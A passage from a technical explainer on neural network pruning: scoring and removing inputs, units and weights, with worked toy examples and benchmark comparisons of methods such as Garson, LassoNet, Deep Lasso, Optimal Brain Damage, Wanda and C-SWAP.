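With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect it 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs.

The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that optimise directly for the task, such as searching for the smallest region of a picture that changes the predicted class when blurred. Such a search runs the network on the changes the user cares about, so it doesn't have to infer their effects from a total. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and note that these methods have done better than SHAP and integrated gradients on many tasks. But nobody has established mathematically when they are reliable, and a region found by blurring may not be the right one for a user who plans to change the picture in another way.

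## Which inputs can a network do without?

Pruning the input layer means finding inputs that a network can lose for good. Each removed input deletes a column from the first layer's weight table, and nobody has to collect that input any more. Accuracy can also improve, because networks easily fit accidental patterns in useless inputs. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train the network on all the inputs.
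2. Score each input over many examples.
3. Remove the input or inputs with the lowest scores.
4. Retrain the smaller network and check its loss.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss rises too far.

### Scores from the weights alone

The oldest scores use only the trained weights. For a network with one hidden layer, let wij be the weight from input i into hidden unit j, and vj the weight from that unit to the output. Garson's method, from 1991, multiplies the weights along each route from an input to the output, adds up the sizes of the products and divides by the total for all inputs. Olden's method keeps the signs and doesn't divide:

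Garson: Σj |wij·vj| / Σk Σj |wkj·vj|  
Olden: Σj wij·vj

In the small network, the products add up to 2·2 = 4 for x1, 1·2 + 0.5·1 = 2.5 for x2 and 0.1 for x3. Garson's shares are 61%, 38% and 1.5%. Olden's scores are the sums themselves, which equal the gradients at (1, 1, 1) because both hidden units are on there. At (0.4, 1, 1), h1 is off and x1 has no influence, but neither method's scores change. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) criticises both methods for considering only the weights.

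R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) points out that taking absolute values loses the direction of an effect. It can also exaggerate the effect's size. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but Garson's method still counts both routes from x to the output, while Olden's correctly gives 0. Olden's method fails on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x. The output depends only on x, but the products of the weights along the two routes are 1 and −1, so Olden's score is 0.

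An earlier review compared these methods on real ecological data, where the true importance of the inputs is unknown. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) instead used simulated data with known relationships, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. Olden's method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Garson's method, the one ecologists used most, did worst. This is good evidence against Garson's method, but it supports Olden's only for data like those simulated. Olden's method can fail badly on other data, as it does with the absolute-value function.

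### Sensitivities, and how to summarise them

Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used the gradient of each output with respect to each input. For one hidden layer this is Olden's sum with two extra factors, the slopes of the hidden unit and of the output unit:

∂y/∂xi = y′ · Σj vj·hj′·wij

The slopes depend on the example, so the scores do too, and pruning needs a summary over the dataset. Zurada considered the root mean square, the mean absolute value and the maximum. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, show that all three belong to one family. With sn for the gradient at example n and N examples:

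Mα = (Σn |sn|^α / N)^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 gives the mean absolute value and α = 2 the root mean square, and as α grows the result approaches the maximum. The choice matters when an input has a large effect on only a few examples. For the earlier dataset with one example at (1, 1, 1) and nine at (0.4, 1, 1), the summaries are:

| Summary of the gradients | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
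| Root mean square | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| Maximum | 4 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The mean ranks x2 first, and the other two measures rank x1 first. Zurada notes that using the maximum keeps inputs that matter in only a small share of examples from being pruned, but a few noisy examples can then keep a useless input in the network. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues suggest plotting Mα against α. If the curve rises steeply, the input matters much more in some regions of the data than in others, which a single average can't show.

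Gradients also depend on units, so Zurada multiplies each one by the input's range and divides it by the output's range. In the ten examples, x2 and x3 never vary, so their scaled scores are 0. An engineer can drop both if retraining moves their constant contribution into the biases.

Zurada sorts the inputs by score and removes those below the largest gap, if that gap is clearly larger than every other (twice as large, in the experiments). In one test, a network had four inputs and two outputs. One output depended on x1 and x2, the other on x2 and x3, and only x4 had low scores for both. Without x4, the network trained to the same accuracy in fewer cycles. When Zurada removed a needed input instead, the error stayed near 0.25, compared with a target of 0.001.

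A noisier test had 20 inputs, seven of them relevant. Two of the seven had been scaled down to have very little influence, and they ranked below some inputs with no influence. All three summaries put the inputs in the same order, but with the maximum, no gap between the inputs' values was large enough to justify removing the lower-ranked ones.

### Remove, retrain, rescore

The gradient of the loss is an alternative to the gradient of the output. Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, estimates the cost of setting an input to zero as

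|∂L/∂xi · xi|

and takes the average or the maximum over the examples. This has an awkward consequence for a well-trained network. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the output times twice the error, so if the network fits every example perfectly, every input scores 0. Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev, in *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, get around this by shifting the weights slightly at random and averaging the gradients over several such shifts.

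Removing one input at a time is slow, so Mirkes also describes a faster version that removes the lowest-scoring half at once and retrains. If the loss is too high, it restores the saved network and tries half as many. *Data-Driven Identification of Biomarkers for In Situ Monitoring of Drug Treatment*, a study of bladder cancer samples, describes FeaSel-Net, which prunes inputs while the network is still training. It removes 20% of the remaining inputs each time accuracy stays above 98%. Ten such rounds would leave about 11% of the inputs.

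Removing several inputs on the strength of one set of scores is risky when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, with half the examples at (1, 1, 1) and half at (0, 0, 1). The small network's outputs, 2.6 and 0.1, are the correct answers. If an engineer scores each input by how much the error rises after retraining without it, the result is:

- Without x1, the network can use x2 in its place, so x1 scores 0.
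- Without x2, it can use x1, so x2 also scores 0.
- Without x3, which is always 1, a bias can supply the missing 0.1, so x3 scores 0 too.

All three inputs look dispensable, but if the engineer removes both x1 and x2, the network can't distinguish the two kinds of example. The best it can do is output 1.35 for every example, which gives a mean squared error of 1.56. If the engineer removes only x1 and then rescores the remaining inputs, x2 scores 1.56 and x3 still scores 0, so the engineer removes x3 next and keeps x2.

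Scores that don't involve retraining tend to make the opposite mistake. The root mean square gradients on these examples are 2.83 for x1, 1.80 for x2 and 0.1 for x3, so a cut at the largest gap keeps both copies. With many copies, though, each copy's score can be too low. Suppose a network spreads an effect of 2.0 evenly over ten copies of an input, and another input has an effect of 0.3. Each copy scores 0.2, so removing the ten lowest-scoring inputs would delete the strongest signal. If the engineer instead removes one copy at a time, and retraining spreads the effect evenly over the rest, then after four removals each remaining copy scores 0.33. That is above the other input's 0.3, so the next cut won't remove a copy.

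Rescoring prevents these failures, but it doesn't give a unique answer. *NeuralSens* notes that stepwise removal can give different results depending on the order of removal and the starting weights. Mirkes gives an example with 31 US presidential elections, each described by 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a recession in the election year. Five questions were enough to predict the winners, but different starting weights and pruning procedures produced different small networks. Two of these networks used seven questions between them and disagreed on 30 of the 128 possible sets of answers to those seven. An input's absence from a pruned network is therefore weak evidence that the input carries no information, and causal conclusions need even more care when inputs are correlated.

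### Selecting inputs during training

Instead of training a network and then scoring it, one can add a penalty to the loss so that training itself switches inputs off. The simplest version penalises the weights that leave each input. Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, write it as

α·L + (1 − α) · Σi √(Σj wij²)

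where α sets how much the loss L counts relative to the penalty. The square root measures the length of a whole column of the weight table. Its pull towards zero doesn't weaken as the column shrinks, so training can remove an input completely. In the small network the lengths are 2 for x1, 1.12 for x2 and 0.1 for x3.

These lengths are easy to distort. If we divide the weights and bias of h1 by 40 and multiply its output weight by 40, every prediction stays the same. But the length for x1 falls from 2 to 0.05, below that of x3. Training with this penalty can therefore shrink the first layer and enlarge later ones without using fewer inputs. Deep Lasso, which Cherepanova and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by penalising gradients instead of weights:

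α·L + (1 − α) · Σi √(Σn (∂L/∂xi at example n)²)

They prove that in linear regression this is equivalent to the lasso.

LassoNet adds a direct linear connection from each input to the output, so the prediction becomes a linear part θ·x plus the network's output. It then limits every first-layer weight by the size of that input's direct connection:

|wij| ≤ M·|θi|

When the penalty drives θi to zero, it also disconnects the input from the hidden units. Gradually increasing the penalty removes more and more inputs, which gives a series of networks to choose from.

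Learned gates multiply each input by a number between 0 and 1. In the method of *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), the gate for input i is

zi = max(0, min(1, μi + noise))

Training adjusts μi, and the penalty is the expected number of open gates. The noise occasionally opens a nearly closed gate, so a useful input can still be detected during training. Li, Zhang and Sun instead use hard thresholding, which sets small values to exactly zero at intervals while a shallow network trains.

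Selecting inputs during training lets the network adapt as inputs are removed, but someone has to choose the strength of the penalty, which often requires training several times. Scoring inputs after training works on an existing network, but it can only reveal what that network has learned, which is a severe limit when most inputs are noise.

### Inputs that matter only together

The standard hard case is XOR, or "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs, x1 and x2, is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the answer is 1 half the time whatever the value of x1, and the same holds for x2. So neither input alone helps predict the answer, although the two together determine it.

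Any method that tests inputs one by one therefore fails. So does forward selection, which starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, because neither input helps without the other. Backward elimination starts with both, and removing either raises the best achievable squared error from 0 to 0.25. *Learning Non-Linear Feature Maps* (2013) reports that, with 300 examples and 100 inputs, greedy forward selection missed both relevant inputs, whereas the backward version of the same method did well.

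*ManiFeSt* (2022) reports that, in a test with 100 binary inputs and only 50 examples, its method found the two relevant inputs and every competing method except ReliefF failed. ReliefF scores each input separately, but it compares similar examples to do so, which brings in information about the other inputs.

Decision trees struggle with XOR. A tree splits the data on one input at a time, and splitting on x1 leaves the same mixture of answers in both halves, so x1 scores no better than noise. Large collections of trees can still succeed because some trees split on one relevant input by chance, which makes the other useful for the next split. In the experiments with stochastic gates, only the gates and the tree methods gave the two relevant inputs the best possible median rank. *Benchmarking Relief-Based Feature Selection Methods for Bioinformatics Data Mining* (2017) tested combinations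 of two to five inputs, and only repeated elimination with a tree ensemble solved all of them. The researchers expected this success to disappear quickly with more than 20 inputs.

Redundancy and combination can also occur together. *Gradient Boosted Feature Selection* (2019) used three inputs, x, y and z. The answer depended on a non-linear combination of x and y, and z was a weighted sum of the two. A sparse linear classifier correctly dropped z but also dropped x, and it misclassified 54.05% of the test examples. A tree-based method kept x and y and made no errors.

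### Comparisons on synthetic data

Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, hid a few relevant inputs among random ones and asked about 20 methods to find them. Each dataset had 1,000 examples and up to 2,048 inputs. In the dataset called RING, the answer depends on whether two inputs place a point inside a ring, so each input carries some information alone. Another dataset used XOR, and a third combined the two. The score is the percentage of the relevant inputs that a method ranked at the top, averaged over all the dataset sizes:

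| Method | RING | XOR | RING and XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 |
| mRMR | 100 | 11.4 | 81.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 |
| CancelOut (learned gates, sigmoid version) | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 |
| Gradient | 31.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.3 | 56.8 | 34.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 33.3 | 55.3 | 32.9 |

mRMR doesn't use a network. It picks inputs that are individually informative about the answer but not about each other, which is why it fails on XOR. The averages include easy cases with only two or four inputs, so even a random ranking would score about 18% on RING and XOR.

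The three attribution methods at the bottom differ by only a few points, although they can disagree a lot on a single prediction. All three were applied to the same network, which predicted little better than chance on RING once there were more than 32 inputs. A better attribution method can't recover a pattern that the network never learned. Passemiers and colleagues also trained a network on only random inputs, and 64 inputs were enough for it to memorise the answers to all 1,000 examples. LassoNet didn't memorise them even with 2,048 inputs, probably because it tests each level of sparsity on held-out data.

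On 11 real datasets, Passemiers and colleagues kept the top-ranked inputs and measured how well a random forest could predict from them. Selection by random forest had the best average rank, 6.3, followed by LassoNet at 7.2 and gradient times input at 7.5. Most of the differences in accuracy were tiny, but running times varied widely. The random forest took 11 seconds on average and gradient times input 19, compared with 6,843 for LassoNet and 12,076 for sampled Shapley values. Using a random forest to judge the selections may have favoured inputs that a random forest had picked.

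### Comparisons on tables of real data

Cherepanova and colleagues judged the choices with neural networks instead. They took 12 real datasets and added extra inputs of three kinds: random noise, noisy copies of the original inputs, and products of two original inputs. Each method then kept as many inputs as the dataset had originally, and a new network trained on those. When three quarters of the inputs were extras and the new network was an ordinary fully connected one, the average ranks were as follows (lower is better):

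| Selection method | Noise | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |
| Testing each input alone | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Lasso (linear model) | 4.33 | 5.00 | 3.67 |
| Penalty on first-layer weights | 4.41 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |

Pure noise is easy to reject, even by testing each input alone. That test fails on noisy copies of useful inputs, because a copy also predicts the answer. Many published methods have been tested mainly on added noise, so their results may be weak evidence of how they perform on real tables, where unnecessary inputs are more often redundant than random.

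The rankings don't show how much each method improved accuracy. When three quarters of the inputs were noise, selection by random forest raised accuracy on a dataset of hand gestures from 41.7% to 61.0%, while Deep Lasso reached 47.9%. On a dataset of forest types, the best methods raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over using every input. Selection can also lower accuracy sharply. When products of the original inputs were added, using only the inputs XGBoost chose cut accuracy on one dataset from 95.2% to 45.9%.

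Deep Lasso did best overall in this table, but its inventors ran the comparison, and its lead depends on the network. When a transformer for tabular data replaced the ordinary network and half the inputs were noise, random forest ranked 1.75, XGBoost 1.91 and Deep Lasso 3.66. Random forest and XGBoost are therefore sensible first choices, since both take little compute, and a gradient-based method is worth trying when many inputs are copies or combinations of others.

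*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a new method with LassoNet, another deep method called DFS, and the lasso on simulated non-linear data. It varies the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 with 200 inputs, and the number of inputs from 200 to 1,000 with 2,000 examples. The lasso did worst in every setting. It had ranked ahead of LassoNet and both tree methods in Cherepanova and colleagues' test with product features, perhaps because a linear model can use an interaction when the product is already supplied as an input.

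### Dropping different inputs for each example

All these methods remove the same inputs for every example, so they cannot remove an input only for the examples where it doesn't matter. In the small network, x1 matters at (1, 1, 1) but not at (0.4, 1, 1), so a network that selected its inputs separately for each example would use x1 only in the first case.

Image transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture with 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. Because a transformer accepts any number of tokens, it can discard those with low scores partway through its layers. Keeping 98 of the 196 halves the work that later layers do token by token and cuts the comparisons between tokens to a quarter. If a 12-layer model drops the other 98 after its fourth layer, the token-by-token work falls by a third overall.

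The score must take very little compute. A backward pass through the whole model would take more than the pruning saves, so these systems typically use numbers that the forward pass has already produced, such as attention weights, or train a small extra network to predict which tokens matter. Attention weights are a questionable explanation of a prediction, but they can still be good enough to find what to discard. Cherepanova and colleagues tested them for choosing table columns. They scored each column by the average attention it received from a transformer's summary token. When half the columns were extras and the final model was a transformer, this method ranked between 3.4 and 3.8 for all three kinds of extra column, while using every column ranked between 4.1 and 6.6.

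Pruning is harder in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, because the tokens they need depend on the question. Pruning by a score computed from the picture alone may keep the people in the foreground and discard a small street sign, and the model then can't answer a question about the sign. Scoring the tokens after the model has read the question avoids this, but the earlier layers then have to process every token. Neighbouring patches also tend to be nearly identical, so keeping the highest-scoring ones can preserve 20 patches of the same coat. Some methods therefore merge similar tokens instead of deleting them, which keeps a rough record of every part of the picture.

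## How do the scores choose which internal parts to prune?

Any method that scores inputs can also score a hidden unit, an image filter or a single weight. To score one of these parts, we multiply its value by a number a. The network works as before when a = 1, and the part is removed when a = 0. We can then treat a as an extra input with a baseline of zero and take the gradient with respect to it, average that gradient as a falls from 1 to 0, or set a to 0 and measure the change.

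With a switch on each hidden unit, the output of the small network is

y = 2·a1·h1 + a2·h2

At (1, 1, 1) the gradient is 2.0 for a1 and 0.6 for a2. These numbers are also the LRP relevance of the two units and the amounts by which the output falls when we delete them. The three measures agree because the network adds up its units at the end. In a deeper network they usually differ.

An engineer who has to drop a unit would drop h2, lowering the output from 2.6 to 2.0. Dropping the input x3 instead would lower it only to 2.5, but would remove one non-zero weight rather than three. When parts differ in size, the engineer therefore has to weigh each part's score against how much removing it saves.

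### The error with and without a unit

Mozer and Smolensky used such switches in 1988. They defined the relevance of unit i as

relevance = E without unit i − E with unit i

where E is the error on the training set. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training set for every unit, so they approximated it by −∂E/∂ai at ai = 1. One backward pass per example gives this derivative for all the units. The approximation assumes that the error keeps changing at the same rate all the way from ai = 1 to ai = 0.

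That assumption fails badly for squared error. Suppose the target at (1, 1, 1) is 2.7. Deleting h1 raises the squared error from 0.01 to 4.41, but the derivative predicts a rise of only 0.4. Like Mirkes's scores for inputs, the predicted rise shrinks as the remaining error shrinks. With the absolute error, |target − output|, the derivative correctly predicts a rise of 2.0. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with the squared error but scored units with the absolute error.

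In one test, using squared error instead of absolute error reversed the ranking of a network's two hidden units. The network had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, and also in one exceptional case, when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit handled the rule and the other handled the exception. Absolute error gave the rule unit a score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, while squared error gave them 0.029 and 0.033. The network learned the exception last, so its remaining error was largest there, and that single case dominated the squared-error scores.

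The absolute error has its own weakness when an output overshoots the target. If the target is 2.5, the output of 2.6 is slightly too high, and the derivative predicts that deleting h1 will lower the error by 2.0. Deleting it actually raises the error by 1.8. Mozer and Smolensky didn't have this problem because their targets were −1 and 1, the ends of the output's range, so an output could not overshoot.

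They then removed the lowest-scoring unit, retrained the network and repeated the process. On a small logic task, networks that started with eight hidden units and were pruned to four learned it in every run, whereas 17% of the networks that started with four failed.

### Using the curvature of the loss

Training stops near a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, so a first derivative may say little about what a deletion costs. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used the second derivative instead, which measures how sharply the loss curves upward as a weight moves away from its trained value:

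saliency = ½ · ∂²L/∂w² · w²

Computing these second derivatives takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The formula rests on three assumptions:

- Training has converged, so the gradient is zero.
- The loss follows a quadratic curve all the way to w = 0.
- Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. The predicted rise in loss matched the real one for up to about 800 deletions. Beyond that, the interactions between weights became too large to ignore. By retraining the network, they could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no change in performance.

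*Second order derivatives for network pruning* argues against the last assumption and introduces a successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, that accounts for interactions between weights. This requires much more computation.

### First-order Taylor scores

A Taylor expansion estimates a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another. Keeping only the first derivative gives the gradient of the loss times the weight, the same calculation as gradient times input. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, square it:

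score = (∂L/∂w · w)²

Squaring keeps positive and negative products from cancelling when they are averaged across batches. If the product is +0.1 on one batch and −0.1 on the next, its average is 0, but the average of the squares is 0.01. The score therefore remains useful after training, when the average gradient is close to zero. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) derives a similar score by dropping the first-order term and estimating the curvature from squared gradients, so the squared score can also be seen as a rough substitute for Optimal Brain Damage.

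To score a whole unit, one can add the products for its weights and square the sum, or square each product and add the squares. For h1, again with a right answer of 2.7, the products are −0.8 for the weight from x1, −0.4 for the weight from x2 and +0.8 for the bias. Their sum is −0.4, the same as the derivative for the switch a1, and its square is 0.16. Squaring first gives 1.44. Molchanov and colleagues found that adding first agrees poorly with the measured effect of removal when a unit has many weights, and they normally square first unless they put switches in the network.

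One experiment tested whether it is reasonable to choose units one at a time, using every possible combination of deletions in the first layer of a small image network, which has only 16 filters. When only a few filters were deleted, the best combination was not much better than repeatedly deleting the single least harmful filter.

The 2023 survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that first-order scores are much faster to compute than second-order ones, but pruning with them loses slightly more accuracy. It also notes that an earlier first-order score, based on a filter's output values instead of its weights, fails in networks with skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers.

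### Weight size, with and without the input

The simplest score is the size of the weight, |w|, which requires no data or derivatives. A unit can be scored by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. But a small weight may multiply a large input. If x3 is typically 50 instead of 1, it contributes 0.1·50 = 5 to the output through the smallest weight in the network.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, found this to be a serious problem in language models. Once such models have about 6 billion weights, a few of their hidden values become about 100 times larger than the rest. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to unit i as

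score = |wij| · ‖xj‖

where ‖xj‖ is the square root of the sum of xj² over all the tokens in the reference samples. Wanda needs a forward pass but no gradients.

Suppose the small network's input is (1, 1, 50) and its output of 7.5 is correct. The scores for the first layer's four non-zero weights, and the squared error after deleting each, are:

| Weight | Size | Wanda | First-order Taylor | Optimal Brain Damage | Actual squared error |
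|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 into h1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| x2 into h1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| x2 into h2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x3 into h2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Pruning by size would delete the weight from x3 first, which is the worst choice. Wanda ranks that weight highest. But Wanda's scores are based only on the sum inside each unit, so they leave out both the weight of 2 that connects h1 to the output and the threshold in h1. The weights from x1 and x2 into h1 get different scores, although deleting either one switches h1 off.

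Optimal Brain Damage is exact for three of the weights. It overestimates how much deleting the weight from x1 raises the loss, because h1 switches off halfway through the deletion and the loss stops rising, which breaks the quadratic assumption. For deleting both weights into h2, it predicts an error of 25.25, but the actual error is 30.25 because the two changes in the output add up before being squared. The first-order scores are all zero because the output is exactly right, but a real network almost never fits every batch this well.

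Sun and colleagues show that the Optimal Brain Damage formula gives the square of Wanda's score if we replace the network's loss with the squared change in a single layer's output. Wanda therefore saves computation on the assumption that preserving each layer's output also preserves the network's.

### Relevance and integrated gradients

Yeom and colleagues score an image filter by adding up its LRP relevance over all positions in the picture. To explain a prediction, LRP starts from the output score, but for pruning they start from 1 for every reference sample, so samples on which the network is very confident don't count more than the others. At (1, 1, 1), h1 then gets 2.0/2.6 = 0.77 and h2 gets 0.23.

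Pruning by relevance can remove different neurons from pruning by weight size. In toy networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, Yeom and colleagues compared the 250 neurons that would be removed first under each score. The two sets overlapped by between 0.2% and 9.8%, compared with about 8% expected for two random sets. Yet pruning by either score preserved the networks' behaviour on the training data fairly well. Networks with this many spare neurons can lose many different sets of them, so successful pruning doesn't show that the removed neurons were the only unimportant ones.

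Other backward methods can supply the scores. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) describes DyFiP, which uses DeepLIFT to choose filters to prune while the network is running.

Gradient-based scores have the same saturation problem with weights as with inputs. Suppose the input to the earlier saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is w·x, with w = 2 and x = 1. The gradient for w is 0, so gradient times weight is also 0, but deleting w lowers the output from 1 to 0.

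Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, solve this by shrinking a unit's weights W towards zero in steps and measuring the gradient of the network's output F at each step:

score = Σs ‖μˢ·W‖ · ‖∇F at μˢ·W‖

Here s counts the steps and μ is a number just below 1, such as 0.9. In the example, w shrinks from 2 to 1.8, 1.62 and so on. The gradient is 0 until w falls below 1, and 1 from then on. With enough steps, the terms add up to about 9.6. Each step reduces the weight by a tenth of its current value, so the sum has to be multiplied by 0.1. This gives 0.96, close to the true loss of 1. SInGE leaves out this constant factor because it doesn't affect the ranking.

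Yvinec and colleagues also found that the gradients of some neurons in a real image network started low and rose sharply as the weights shrank. SInGE has to calculate the gradients at every step as they shrink. Deleting a neuron also changes the gradients of those that remain, so SInGE recomputes the scores after each deletion.

### Shapley values and direct ablation

Direct ablation sets the switch to 0 and measures the result, so the effect of that one deletion is measured exactly. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each attention head in a language model by how much the loss on a given task rises, on average, when that head is masked.

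Even exact measurements of the effect of deleting each unit can mislead when two units duplicate each other. As with duplicate inputs, deleting either one alone does no harm, so both score 0 and an engineer may delete both, even if the network needs one of them.

When two units do the same job, Shapley values computed for units split the credit equally between them. This protects both from pruning, even though the network needs only one. Rescoring after each deletion handles this case better, as it does for inputs. Exact Shapley values also take too much computation for networks with many units, so in practice one samples the orders in which units are added or scores a few large parts, such as whole layers.

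Rescoring after every deletion also takes a lot of computation. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 filters. Deleting 1,000 of them one by one, and testing every remaining filter each time, would take about 3.7 million tests.

Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, reduce this to one test per unit. They disconnect a unit and measure the relative change in the probability p of the correct class:

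effect = average of (p without the unit − p with it) / p with it

C-SWAP then runs a statistical test for each class to check whether the change is larger than chance would explain. A unit is neutral if no class shows a significant change. Otherwise, it is critical if its average effect is negative, meaning the network does worse without it, and detrimental if the effect is positive. C-SWAP works from the last layers back to the first and deletes each neutral or detrimental unit before testing the next, so every test takes the earlier deletions into account. If this doesn't shrink the network enough, C-SWAP also deletes critical units in order of their effect.

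The pruning procedure mattered more than the choice of score. Bauvin and colleagues compared C-SWAP with ranking units once by the same effect and pruning from that fixed list. Averaged over four image networks, the area under the curve of accuracy against pruning was 67.5 for C-SWAP and 39.7 for the fixed list. A fixed list ranked by integrated gradients reached 39.9.

The test may not scale well to many classes. With ten classes and a 5% threshold, a unit with no real effect has about a 40% chance of appearing significant in at least one class. With 1,000 classes, this would happen to nearly every unit, so almost none would be classed as "neutral". Bauvin and colleagues accept some false alarms to keep units that matter to only one class.

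### From scores to a smaller network

Despite these differences, most methods follow an extended version of the loop for pruning inputs:

1. Choose reference samples that resemble the inputs the pruned network will process.
2. Run the network on each sample and score every part.
3. Average each part's scores over the samples.
4. Rank the parts, either within each layer or across the whole network.
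5. Remove the lowest-ranked parts, along with any connections that no longer lead anywhere.
6. Fine-tune the network, if there is enough data and computing time.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when the network is small enough or its performance falls too far.

The number of reference samples varies widely. Hatefi and colleagues use ten pictures per class, C-SWAP uses 128 per class, and Wanda uses 128 stretches of text in total. Molchanov and colleagues average over 30 batches of 256 pictures on ImageNet. The scores also depend on which samples are used. When Hatefi and colleagues restrict the samples to a few classes, such as two breeds of corgi, pruning by the scores leaves a smaller network for just those classes.

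In the small network, the samples and the averaging can determine which unit is pruned first. Over the ten examples used earlier (one at (1, 1, 1) and nine at (0.4, 1, 1)), the average relevance, starting from the output score, is 0.2 for h1 and 0.6 for h2, so h1 would now be pruned first. But deleting h2 gives a lower mean squared error. It changes all ten outputs by 0.6, which gives an error of 0.36, while deleting h1 changes one output by 2.0, which gives 0.4.

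Fine-tuning strengthens the case for pruning h2. Because h2 has the value 0.6 in all ten examples, an output bias of 0.6 can replace it with no loss. Mozer and Smolensky had already pointed out that a bias can replace a unit whose activity hardly varies. A score that measures the effect of replacing a unit with its average, rather than with zero, would have shown straight away that h2 is dispensable.

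Ranking across the whole network lets the scores determine how much each layer loses, but this works only if scores from different layers are comparable. Weight sizes are not comparable, because shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's can leave every prediction unchanged. LRP gives every layer about the same total relevance, which puts wide layers at a disadvantage because they split that total among more filters. If the total is 1, the average filter gets 0.016 in a layer of 64 filters and 0.002 in a layer of 512. Pruning by a global ranking can also remove so much of one layer that nothing connects the input to the output, as happened with some of the scores Yeom and colleagues tested.

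Ranking within layers prevents this but forces every layer to lose the same share. Wanda removes the same share of the weights into each unit. In the small network at (1, 1, 1), ranking the four non-zero first-layer weights together by Wanda's score and removing half deletes both weights into h2, and the output is 2.0. Removing half of the weights into each unit instead deletes one of the weights into h1, which switches h1 off, and the output is only 0.5. But Sun and colleagues found that ranking within each unit worked consistently better in language models. They didn't find this in image classifiers, so the best grouping seems to depend on the kind of network.

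Removing more parts at once is faster but tends to be less accurate. Molchanov and colleagues usually remove about 2% of the original filters before rescoring the rest, because each filter's contribution changes as others are removed.

### Negative scores first, or scores near zero?

Some scores can be negative, so the "lowest" score could mean the most negative one or the one closest to zero. Suppose a network has four units that contribute 2.0, 0.6, 0.01 and −0.5 to the score of the correct class. Removing the most negative unit first raises the class score by 0.5, while removing the unit closest to zero first lowers it by 0.01.

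A unit that lowers the correct class's score on one input may still be needed for others. In a picture of a corgi next to a cat, the units that respond to the cat lower the score for "corgi". Deleting them makes the network more confident about this picture, but it may then start calling cats corgis. A unit whose own score is near zero has little effect in either direction. Hatefi and colleagues give this as the reason that removing such units first gave them the highest pruning rates.

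The method averages each unit's scores before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores can cancel, and a unit that affects every prediction can be among the first pruned. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent this cancellation.

When the score measures performance, a negative score instead means that the network does better on the reference samples without the unit, so C-SWAP deletes such units. Molchanov and colleagues also accept that some units do harm, but their squared score treats a large improvement from removing a unit like a large loss, and so keeps the unit. Deleting it seems reasonable if there are enough reference samples to be sure that the harm is real. With few samples, the squared score is more cautious. Yeom and colleagues use a positive-only rule, which never produces a negative score.

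### Learning the ranking

All these methods calculate scores that may not give a good order of removal. With a learned mask, training adjusts the scores until they do, while the network's weights stay fixed. Older learned masks rely on a penalty, as the learned gates for inputs do, and need a new training run for each level of sparsity.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one set of scores for all levels at once. Every part has a score s, which starts at 0, and each training step works as follows:

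1. Draw a random budget k, the number of parts to keep.
2. Give each part a mask value between 0 and 1, using σ(s + c). The function σ is an S-shaped curve, and c is a constant chosen so that the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the network with each part's value mixed with its value on a contrasting input. A mask value of 0.8 means 80% of the part's own value and 20% of the other.
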